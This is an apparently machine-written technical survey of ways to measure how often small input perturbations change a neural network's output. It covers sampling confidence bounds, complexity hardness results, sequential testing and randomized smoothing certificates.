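# Sampling versus exact methods for measuring how often a neural network's output changes under input perturbation

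## What is being measured and why an exact answer is hard

Quantitative verification of neural networks measures how often a network's output has some stated property as its input varies. The best-studied case is image classification, where small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, sometimes change the class that the network assigns to an image. Most formal work on this problem has aimed either to prove that no small change does this or to find one that does. Quantitative verification instead measures the fraction of all possible small changes that alter the output.

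Sampling estimates the fraction of perturbed inputs that change a network's output by drawing perturbed inputs at random, running the network on each, and counting the changes. Other methods work from the network's weights, using logic solvers or geometric bounds to compute the fraction or prove upper and lower limits on it. Sampling works on very large networks but is weak on rare failures. Solver-based methods give firmer answers, but usually on much smaller networks.

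### Perturbation sets, input distributions and density

For a network $f$ and an original input $x$, the perturbation set is the collection of inputs we choose to count as perturbed versions of $x$. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a sampling tool named PROVERO, uses every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This can be the straight-line distance ($L_2$) or the largest change to any single coordinate ($L_\infty$). For example, an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 around an image contains every image in which no pixel's value differs from the original by more than 0.1.

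For inputs made of bits, *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a perturbation by the number of bits flipped instead. The number of possible perturbed inputs grows fast. For example, a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has about 17 trillion versions with exactly ten pixels flipped.

The input distribution $D$ gives each member of the perturbation set its probability. Most papers use the uniform distribution, under which all members are equally likely. Let $\psi(x')$ be 1 if the network's output on $x'$ has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is then

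$$p = \Pr_{x' \sim D}[\psi(x') = 1] = \int \psi(x')\, dD(x').$$

If the set is finite and $D$ is uniform, the integral equals the number of violating inputs divided by the total number of inputs in the set. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate this way. When the property is "the predicted class differs from the class of $x$", the violation rate is the adversarial density. The same formula works for other properties. For example, for a network that recommends salaries, it could measure the share of applicants whose recommendation changes when only their recorded gender changes.

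As a running example, let the input $(x_1, x_2)$ be uniform on the unit square, and let the output change exactly when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.8. The changed region is a triangle in the top right corner with two sides of length 0.2. Its area is 0.02, so the violation rate is exactly 2%. A random sample of 1,000 points will contain 20 points from the triangle on average, and most samples will contain between 11 and 29.

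The 2% depends on both the network and the input distribution. If each coordinate is instead the larger of two uniform draws, points are more likely to fall near the top right corner, and the violation rate rises to just under 7% with the same network and square. A reported density is therefore hard to interpret without a stated distribution.

Replacing the continuous square with a grid also changes the result, though less. With a grid spacing of 0.1, 3 of the 121 points lie in the changed region (2.5%), and with a spacing of 0.01, 210 of 10,201 do (2.06%). Counting methods need a finite set of points, and Marzari and colleagues argue that discretising loses nothing in practice because computers store numbers to finite precision anyway. That seems right at machine precision, but on a coarse grid, an exact count for the grid can still be slightly wrong for the square.

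### Existence, distance and fraction

A conventional verifier determines whether any input in the perturbation set changes the output. For the unit square, it returns only "yes" and one input that does so. Marzari and colleagues point out that this does not help in choosing between two networks that have both failed. In the 2019 paper, Baluta and colleagues add that training is a random process, so it is hardly surprising that some bad input exists.

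Another common measure is the minimum perturbation, the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a changed output. Attacks give upper bounds on it, because an example found at distance 0.3 proves that the nearest one is no further away. Verifiers give lower bounds by proving that a smaller ball around $x$ contains no input with a changed output. If the original input is at the centre of the unit square, (0.5, 0.5), the square is the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5, and changed outputs begin at (0.9, 0.9), a distance of 0.4.

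The distance to the nearest error and the density of errors can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. The PROVERO paper illustrates this with a drawing of two classifiers and circles of equal distance around one input. The first classifier has the larger minimum perturbation, so it is more robust by the usual measure. But it misclassifies most of the disc around the input, while the second classifier errs closer to the input and over a smaller part of the disc.

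Suppose that a second classifier on the unit square changes its output only inside a small square of side 0.05, centred at (0.6, 0.5). Its nearest changed output is more than five times closer than the triangle classifier's (a distance of 0.075 instead of 0.4), but its density of changed outputs is only an eighth as large (0.0025 instead of 0.02).

Which measure matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Baluta and colleagues themselves raise the objection to density that an attacker will look for the weakest point, so the distance to that point may be the only quantity worth knowing. Their main reply concerns randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Of the two classifiers in their drawing, only the second classifies the input correctly once smoothed, so it is the better choice for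 this defence. They also note that the minimum perturbation is hard to determine for large networks, where attacks keep improving and verifiers time out. The reply is convincing for smoothing, and it extends to sensor noise and other perturbations that nobody has chosen, but it does not answer the objection when an attacker can search the perturbation set.

### What counts as an answer

Methods for measuring the fraction return answers of quite different strength. The strongest is an exact value, such as 0.02 for the triangle.

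The next kind of answer is a proven lower and upper bound on the rate. If we divide the unit square into 100 cells of side 0.1, one cell lies wholly inside the changed region (edges aside) and two more lie partly inside it, so the rate must be between 0.01 and 0.03. Cells of side 0.01 narrow this range to between 0.019 and 0.021. These bounds don't depend on chance, and smaller cells can tighten them further.

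An estimate with a confidence level is weaker, because an unlucky sample can make it wrong. Suppose 23 of 1,000 random points fall in the triangle. The estimate is 0.023, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.034. The 95% means that if many people repeated the sampling, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This holds regardless of the network's internal structure, provided the points are drawn independently from the stated distribution.

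Some methods return an estimate with no guarantee of its accuracy. For example, one can fit a normal curve to sampled values of $x_1 + x_2$ and use the area under the curve above 1.8 as the estimate. This gives 0.025, about a quarter more than the true area of 0.02. With the threshold at 1.98, the same curve gives about 0.008, roughly forty times the true area of 0.0002. Such extrapolations can still be useful when the event is too rare to sample, but the method gives no way to tell how large the error is.

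### Additive and relative error

Guarantees also differ in how they measure the error. An additive guarantee of 0.01 means that the estimate lies within 0.01 of the true fraction. A relative guarantee means that it lies within a fixed factor, however small the fraction is. In the 2019 paper, Baluta and colleagues ask for an estimate $r$ of the true count $R$ such that

$$\frac{R}{1+\epsilon} \le r \le (1+\epsilon)R$$

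with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a true count of one million, $r$ has to fall between about 909,000 and 1,100,000. With a true count of ten, it has to fall between about 9.1 and 11.

Sampling can estimate the rate to within a chosen additive error, and the number of samples that suffices can be calculated in advance. It depends on the tolerance and the confidence level, but not on the number of pixels, the number of weights or the shape of the changed region. A tolerance ten times finer takes up to a hundred times as many samples. An additive guarantee is less useful when the fraction is small. For example, moving the threshold from 1.8 to 1.98 shrinks the triangle, so that the rate is 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 points will then miss the triangle about four times in five, giving an estimate of zero. That estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, so the guarantee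 holds, but it can't show whether failures happen once in 5,000 inputs or never.

A bound on relative error distinguishes a rare event from one that never happens, but the number of samples needed to meet it grows roughly in inverse proportion to the event's rate. Estimating a rate of 0.02 to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence takes roughly 19,000 samples. A rate of 0.0002 takes about 1.9 million, and a rate of 0.000002 takes about 190 million. Plain sampling is therefore infeasible for a rate of one in a trillion.

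A deeper reason for the gap is that, on a finite perturbation set, an estimate with a relative guarantee also shows whether any input changes the output. The estimate must be zero if no input does, because only zero is within a fixed factor of zero, and it must be positive if at least one does. So a fast method with relative error for every network would also be a fast way to find out, up to its confidence level, whether a changed output exists. An additive guarantee does not settle this, because a tolerance of 0.01 cannot separate a rate of zero from a rate of 0.005.

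### NP-completeness and #P-completeness

Complexity theory measures how hard the yes/no question is by how running time grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size, which theorists treat as roughly meaning "fast". NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for all of them.

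The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true/false variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true.

Most networks that verifiers handle use ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether an input with the desired output exists. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ on/off patterns.

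Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, use the pattern of active and inactive ReLU units as the certificate, which places the reachability problem in NP. This repairs a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, which used the input itself as the certificate but did not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. It also means the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

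In the other direction, one builds a network out of a 3-SAT formula. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

equals 0 if all three inputs are 0 and equals 1 otherwise, which is exactly the behaviour of "or". Negation is $1 - x$. Add up the clauses, and the total reaches the number of clauses only when the input satisfies the whole formula. Further units deal with inputs between 0 and 1, where the 2017 proof had another gap. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

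A formula with 50 variables and one satisfying assignment becomes a network whose output changes on just one of $2^{50}$ inputs, about a quadrillion. Sampling almost immediately gives an estimate of zero for the fraction of outputs that change, which is correct to within 0.01, but finding the one input that changes the output is hard.

The counting counterpart of NP is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems of counting how many valid certificates exist. Its standard complete problem is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. The counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so each case needs its own proof. Marzari and colleagues give one for ReLU networks, and Baluta and colleagues (2019) show #P-hardness for binarized networks, whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a certificate exists exactly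 when the count is above zero, and most theorists believe it is much harder.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the questions of distance, existence and number for models with true/false inputs. Some inputs are fixed and the rest are free, and a "completion" assigns a value to every free input. The branching diagrams in the table generalise decision trees.

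| Question | Branching diagrams | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flipping at most $k$ inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do all completions give the same output as the original? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give output 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

(coNP is the mirror image of NP: here the certificate proves a "no", and one completion with a different output is enough.)

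The middle column shows that counting can be hard even when deciding is trivial. A single linear unit adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, as in the unit-square example. Setting each free input to whichever value raises the sum shows whether any completion pushes it over the threshold. Counting all the completions that do so means counting how many subsets of a list of weights have a total above a limit, and no known shortcut works for every list.

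Approximation is also harder for some models than others. Barceló and colleagues find that a single linear unit allows a polynomial-time estimate with bounded relative error, while ReLU networks with hidden layers do not under standard assumptions. The 2019 paper shows that binarized networks do not allow one either unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve with errors only when the correct answer is yes. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

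### What the hardness results imply

If P differs from NP, which remains an open question, these theorems show that no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer for every ReLU network and every perturbation set. They are worst-case results, so they do not imply that a particular trained network is hard to analyse.

Hard cases of the yes/no question are not limited to networks with weights so finely tuned that a little noise would make them easy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The paper proves that, even with this noise, no verifier that is always right can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve everything in NP. Soltanalian notes that the theorem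 does not settle how hard typical trained networks are.

Until recently many papers went further and said that such problems need exponential time. The support for this was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It held that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. The hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): in October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial factor times

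$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. The algorithm determines whether a satisfying assignment exists and also counts them, as does the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an elementary 18-page proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

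At least one result about neural networks depended on the hypothesis that has failed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studied the method of going through every region on which a ReLU network is linear. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ units per hidden layer, the number of regions grows in the worst case like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, which is already $10^{20}$ for 5 inputs, 3 layers and 100 units. The paper concluded that this method is essentially optimal if the hypothesis holds. The method may still be optimal, but that argument no longer supports it. The paper's NP-hardness proofs do not use the hypothesis and are unaffected.

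Counting remains slow because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The same difficulty probably applies to networks, since translating a network into a formula usually adds variables for the values inside it. An algorithm with a better bound in terms of the formula's variables may therefore still be no faster than trying every input. The improvement is also out of reach in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameter choices to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than exhaustive search. Even the faster of the algorithm's two versions needs at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could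 store.

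## Plain random sampling and its confidence bounds

The simplest way to measure a violation rate is to draw $N$ perturbed inputs independently from the input distribution, run the network on each, and record $X_i = 1$ if the output changes and $X_i = 0$ if it does not. Each $X_i$ is 1 with probability $p$, the true violation rate, so the total number of changes $X$ has a binomial distribution, and $\hat p = X/N$ estimates $p$. Baluta and colleagues note that the trials have to be independent, which they would not be if the network stored information from one input and used it on the next. Internal randomness in the network is not a problem.

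Suppose the output changes in 20 of 1,000 samples, so $\hat p = 0.02$. The margin of error around this estimate depends a good deal on which bound the analyst uses.

### Three bounds on one sample

Hoeffding's inequality limits the additive error:

$$\Pr[|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon] \le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $N = 1000$ gives $\epsilon \approx 0.043$, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.063. The interval is this wide because the inequality has to hold for every $p$, including $p = 1/2$, where the variance of a single sample is 0.25. At $p = 0.02$ the variance is less than a twelfth of that. Because the inequality holds for every $p$, about 18,400 samples are enough to keep the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the rate.

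The multiplicative Chernoff bound limits the relative error instead:

$$\Pr[\hat p \ge (1+\epsilon)p] \le e^{-Np\epsilon^2/3}, \qquad \Pr[\hat p \le (1-\epsilon)p] \le e^{-Np\epsilon^2/2}.$$

(The second inequality holds for $\epsilon$ up to 1. The first holds up to about 1.8 and fails well beyond that.) With a 2.5% error probability allowed on each side, the values of $p$ compatible with 20 changes range from 0.0097 to 0.036.

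Both inequalities come from the same argument. For any $\lambda > 0$, the event $X \ge a$ is the same as $e^{\lambda X} \ge e^{\lambda a}$, and Markov's inequality bounds its probability by $E[e^{\lambda X}]/e^{\lambda a}$. Because the tosses are independent, the expectation is a product of $N$ identical factors, and one then chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the bound. Hoeffding's version replaces each factor with an upper bound that does not depend on $p$, while Chernoff's keeps $p$ and so is tighter when $p$ is small. Writers use the names inconsistently, and *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) notes in a footnote that some call the additive inequality "Chernoff-Hoeffding".

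The Clopper–Pearson interval does without inequalities and works from the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit is the rate at which 20 or more changes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 20 or fewer would. For $k$ changes in $N$ samples and failure probability $\alpha$, these limits are quantiles of the beta distribution, which standard software provides:

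$$\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, k,\, N-k+1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, k+1,\, N-k\right).$$

| Bound | 95% interval for 20 changes in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.063 |
| Multiplicative Chernoff | 0.0097 to 0.036 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0123 to 0.0307 |

Statisticians call Clopper–Pearson "exact" because its coverage never falls below the stated level, but the coverage is often higher than it needs to be. Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that $N$ samples can produce only $N+1$ different counts, and therefore only $N+1$ intervals, which cannot match the stated coverage exactly for every $p$. With two samples and a nominal 95% lower limit, a true rate of 0.1 is covered 99% of the time, and any rate above 0.224 is always covered.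 Voráček removes this excess by using one extra random number to interpolate between neighbouring intervals, and proves that no valid interval can do better. However, two people with the same data can then get slightly different limits.

When planning a large experiment, the choice of bound can matter more than the network. Baluta and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate to within 0.0005 with 99% confidence takes more than 55 million samples, or over 1,083 GPU hours for a network that takes 70.9 milliseconds per input. They use this figure as the baseline for PROVERO, but it comes from a Chernoff bound made to hold for every possible rate $p$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with about 10.6 million samples, and if the rate is near 0.1, the normal approximation suggests that about 2.4 million would be enough.

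### What zero changes show

If none of the $N$ samples changes the output, the estimate is zero. The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, then shrinks to the single point zero, even though the true rate may be higher.

The correct limit takes one line to derive. If the true rate is $p$, all $N$ samples miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. A clean sample is therefore surprising, at the 5% level, for every rate above the solution of $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which is

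$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

So 1,000 clean samples show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality would only show that it is below 3.9%. For 99.9% confidence the limit rises to $6.9/N$. (These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval keeps only 2.5% for each side, and its upper end is about $3.7/N$.)

The upper confidence bound stays above zero however many samples are drawn without an output change. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million such samples, and some properties of real networks are so rare that ten billion samples contain no instance of them, as the section on multilevel splitting describes.

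### How many samples a small rate needs

The standard deviation of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, 1.96 standard deviations must equal $0.1p$, and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{0.1^2\,p} \approx \frac{384}{p}.$$

The sample has to contain about 384 changes, however many draws that takes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report that their ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, processed 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph in 110 seconds on one graphics card. The times below assume that rate.

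| True rate $p$ | Samples for 10% relative error | Time on one card | Clean samples that would show the rate is below $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38,000 | 42 seconds | 300 |
| one in a million | 384 million | 4.9 days | 3 million |
| one in a billion | 384 billion | 13 years | 3 billion |

The figure of $384/p$ relies on the normal approximation. The Chernoff bound guarantees the same accuracy with about $1107/p$ samples, nearly three times as many. Since $p$ is unknown beforehand, an analyst can instead keep sampling until 384 output changes have appeared. This is valid if the analyst chooses the stopping rule in advance and uses a confidence interval designed for it.

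Faster hardware and many GPUs in parallel make it quite practical to estimate a change rate of one in a million for a small classifier, but they help much less when the rate is one in a billion.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All the bounds so far assume that the analyst fixes $N$ before looking at the data. In practice, the analyst may be tempted to check the interval early and stop if it is favourable, or draw more samples if it is not.

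Suppose an analyst wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate of output changes is below 1%, which takes a batch of 299 samples with no changes. Whenever a change appears, the analyst discards the batch and starts again. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each batch has a 5% chance of having no changes, so the chance of at least one such batch in 14 attempts is 51%, yet the analyst still reports 95% confidence.

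Keeping all the data helps but does not solve the problem. If the analyst computes a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points in a growing sample, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true rate is about 19%. With unlimited checking, a miss is certain eventually. Voráček also notes that an analyst who has used the whole failure probability on an interval from 100,000 samples cannot validly compute a second one from a larger sample if the first is inconclusive.

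The oldest fix is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, which compares two candidate rates, such as 1% and 2%. After each sample, the test updates the ratio of the probability of the data under 2% to its probability under 1%. Each changed output doubles the ratio, and each unchanged output multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The test stops in favour of 2% when the ratio reaches 20, and in favour of 1% when it falls to 1/20. If the true rate is one of the two candidates, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at most 5%, no matter when the test stops. If no outputs change, the test stops after 296 samples.

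A confidence sequence extends this from two candidates to every possible rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of intervals that is valid over an unlimited time horizon. The difference from ordinary intervals, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, is the position of "for all $t$". An ordinary method guarantees the first of these statements, and a confidence sequence the second:

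$$\text{for all } t:\ \Pr[p \in C_t] \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\qquad \Pr[\text{for all } t:\ p \in C_t] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Under the second guarantee, all the intervals in the sequence are simultaneously correct in at least 95% of experiments, so the analyst can stop at any of them, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the total failure probability, $\alpha$, among the checkpoints. Voráček computes a new interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and gives the interval at $2^k$ samples a failure probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\alpha$. At the tenth checkpoint, after 1,024 samples, the failure probability is $\alpha/110$. This widens the interval only moderately because the width depends on the logarithm of the failure probability.

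The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate rate $p$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next sample will be a change, at odds that would be fair if $p$ were the true rate. The gambler splits the money between the two outcomes according to a running estimate $\hat q_i$, computed before each draw as (changes so far + ½)/(samples so far + 1). After $t$ samples the gambler's wealth is

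$$W_t(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \left(\frac{\hat q_i}{p}\right)^{X_i} \left(\frac{1-\hat q_i}{1-p}\right)^{1-X_i}.$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in a fair game ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. So once the wealth in the game for some $p$ reaches 20, one can permanently reject that $p$ at 95% confidence. The confidence interval consists of the rates that have not been rejected. Since the bets do not depend on $p$, one pass through the data is enough to run the games for every $p$.

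For 20 changes in 1,000 samples, the betting method gives an interval from 0.0078 to 0.0406, compared with 0.0123 to 0.0307 for Clopper–Pearson. The betting interval is about 1.8 times as wide because it must remain valid whenever sampling stops. Being able to stop early is more useful when the rate is far from the threshold being tested. For example, the betting method would show that this rate is below 10% long before the thousandth sample.

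Several verification tools use this principle. *PRoA* (2022) tests whether the share of perturbed images that change a classifier's output is below a tolerance, using a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid even when the data determine when sampling stops. *ProTIP* (2024) does the same for text-to-image models. *ProCerDCL* (2026) checks the software that optimises neural networks for particular hardware. It accepts when the upper bound is low enough, rejects when the lower bound is high enough, and returns no verdict if it reaches a fixed maximum number of runs first. PROVERO, the subject of the next section, divides its failure probability among a sequence of separate tests.

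### Testing hundreds of images together

The same problem arises when an analyst tests many images. If each of 500 images gets its own 95% interval, about 25 of the intervals can miss the true rate. If all 500 images had a true rate of 0.3%, about 25 would show no change in 1,000 samples each. An analyst who picked these 25 as the most robust would be mistaken, because their results would differ from the others only by chance.

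If all the intervals must hold at once, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the allowed failure probability by the number of images. With 500 images and a total failure probability of 0.05, each interval gets 0.05/500 = 0.0001. The upper limit from a sample with no output changes then rises from $3/N$ to $9.2/N$, so restoring the original limit takes about three times as many samples per image. The correction does not require the errors on different images to be independent.

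Often the only thing of interest is the share of images that pass, and then a milder correction is enough. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images with a failure probability of $\alpha = 0.001$ each. The chance that at least one of the 500 results is wrong can be as high as 39%, but more than a handful of wrong ones is very unlikely. Let $s$ be the observed share of $m$ images that pass, and write $L = \ln(1/\rho)$. Their appendix proves that with probability at least $1-\rho$ the true share is at least

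$$\frac{s - \alpha - t}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{where } t = \frac{L}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2L}{m}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, the correction lowers an observed share of 49% to a guaranteed 48%. The authors call this difference negligible and leave the correction out of their main results, which seems fair. The choice of images adds more uncertainty. For a share near one half, a random sample of 500 images estimates the share among all images only to within about 4 percentage points.

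### Randomized smoothing: from a sampled rate to a worst-case radius

Randomized smoothing uses a sampled rate to get a guarantee about the worst perturbation, which such a rate normally can't provide. The guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier $g$ rather than to the original network $f$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate is added to the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ assigns a noisy copy of $x$ to this most common class. If $f$ also assigns $x$ itself to that class, then $1-p_A$ is the adversarial density of $f$ with Gaussian noise as the input distribution.

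Cohen and colleagues prove that if $p_A > 1/2$, then $g$ returns the same class for every input within a straight-line distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$, for example, is about 2.05.

The proof imagines an attacker who moves the input by a vector $\delta$ of length $r$. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ too. The prediction of $g$ is safe as long as the original class still gets more than half of the moved cloud. All we know about $f$ is that it assigns this class to a region containing a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so we have to assume the region that loses most from the move. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, that region is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It contains all points that lie less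 than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by $r$, and the region's share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $r < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The half-space is also a possible classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ alone. The true radius for a particular network may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which $g$ never changes its output, yet the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

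Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit. The procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many fall in that class, and computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ with failure probability $\alpha = 0.001$. Using the same copies for both steps would tend to overestimate the chosen class's probability. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

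For example, if 20 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified outside the main class, the lower confidence limit is $\underline{p_A} \approx 0.962$ and the certified radius is $1.78\sigma$. With 2,000 of 100,000, the share is the same, but the limit rises to 0.979 and the radius to about $2.03\sigma$. If $p_A$ were known to be exactly 0.98, the radius would be $2.05\sigma$.

### The ceiling set by the sample size

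Even a network that never changes its output gets only a finite radius from a finite sample. If all $n$ copies agree, the zero-change rule gives $\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest radius that the procedure can return is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

| Agreeing samples, $\alpha = 0.001$ | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
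| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | $4.35\sigma$ |

At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples increases the largest certifiable radius by roughly half a noise standard deviation. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certify 29% of the images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2, because the largest possible radius is $3.81 \times 0.5 \approx 1.9$.

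A larger $\sigma$ raises the maximum radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. The best classifier for radius 0.5 certified 49% of images and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, while the best for radius 3 certified 12% and had an ordinary accuracy of 44%. A radius of 1 allows one colour value in one pixel to change from its minimum to its maximum, or 100 such values to change by about a tenth of the range each.

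### The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies to $g$, but the original network $f$ can still change its output for an input right next to $x$. Suppose $f$ errs in a small region beside $x$ that contains a millionth of the noise distribution. In about 90% of runs, all 100,000 noisy copies will agree, and the procedure will return the maximum radius of $3.81\sigma$. That radius is correct for $g$, but an attacker with access to $f$ can still exploit the small region.

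In high dimensions the samples fall far outside the certified ball. An ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves it by a distance of about 97, while the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level is 0.95. The sampling measures how $f$ behaves far from $x$, and the conclusion about $g$ follows from the overlap between the noise distributions around neighbouring inputs.

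Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy $g$, which means running the network many times for each prediction. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. With 10,000 it abstained on 1%. The network usually needs special training as well. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that with $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, smoothing classified and certified 63.4% of test images correctly if training had included noisy images, and 8.4% if it had not. So randomized smoothing is not a test that one can simply apply to an existing network. (The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding errors can invalidate certificates, a problem discussed under "When a proven answer is wrong".)

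### Cutting the sampling cost

The standard 100,000 samples are far more than most images need. In an example from Voráček, where the true value of $p_A$ is 0.5, the chance of wrongly deciding whether it is above 0.4 is about two in a billion with 1,000 samples. Voráček also used confidence sequences to decide whether each CIFAR-10 image was robust at a given radius. The betting method needed on average 531 samples for radius 0.5 and about 2,100 to 2,200 for radii 1.25 and 2. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which checks at four fixed sample sizes and splits the failure probability evenly among them, needed between 1,976 and 4,623.

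These savings depend on asking a yes/no question. When Voráček instead asked for an interval of width 0.01 around $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence, the betting method took nearly 200,000 samples per image, twice the standard number. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how much the radius shrinks when fewer samples are drawn. It combines a normal approximation to the lower limit with an approximate formula for $\Phi^{-1}$, and applies the result to models that process both images and text. Drawing fewer samples can be worthwhile, since cutting the sample from 100,000 to 1,000 in the earlier example reduced the radius by only about an eighth.

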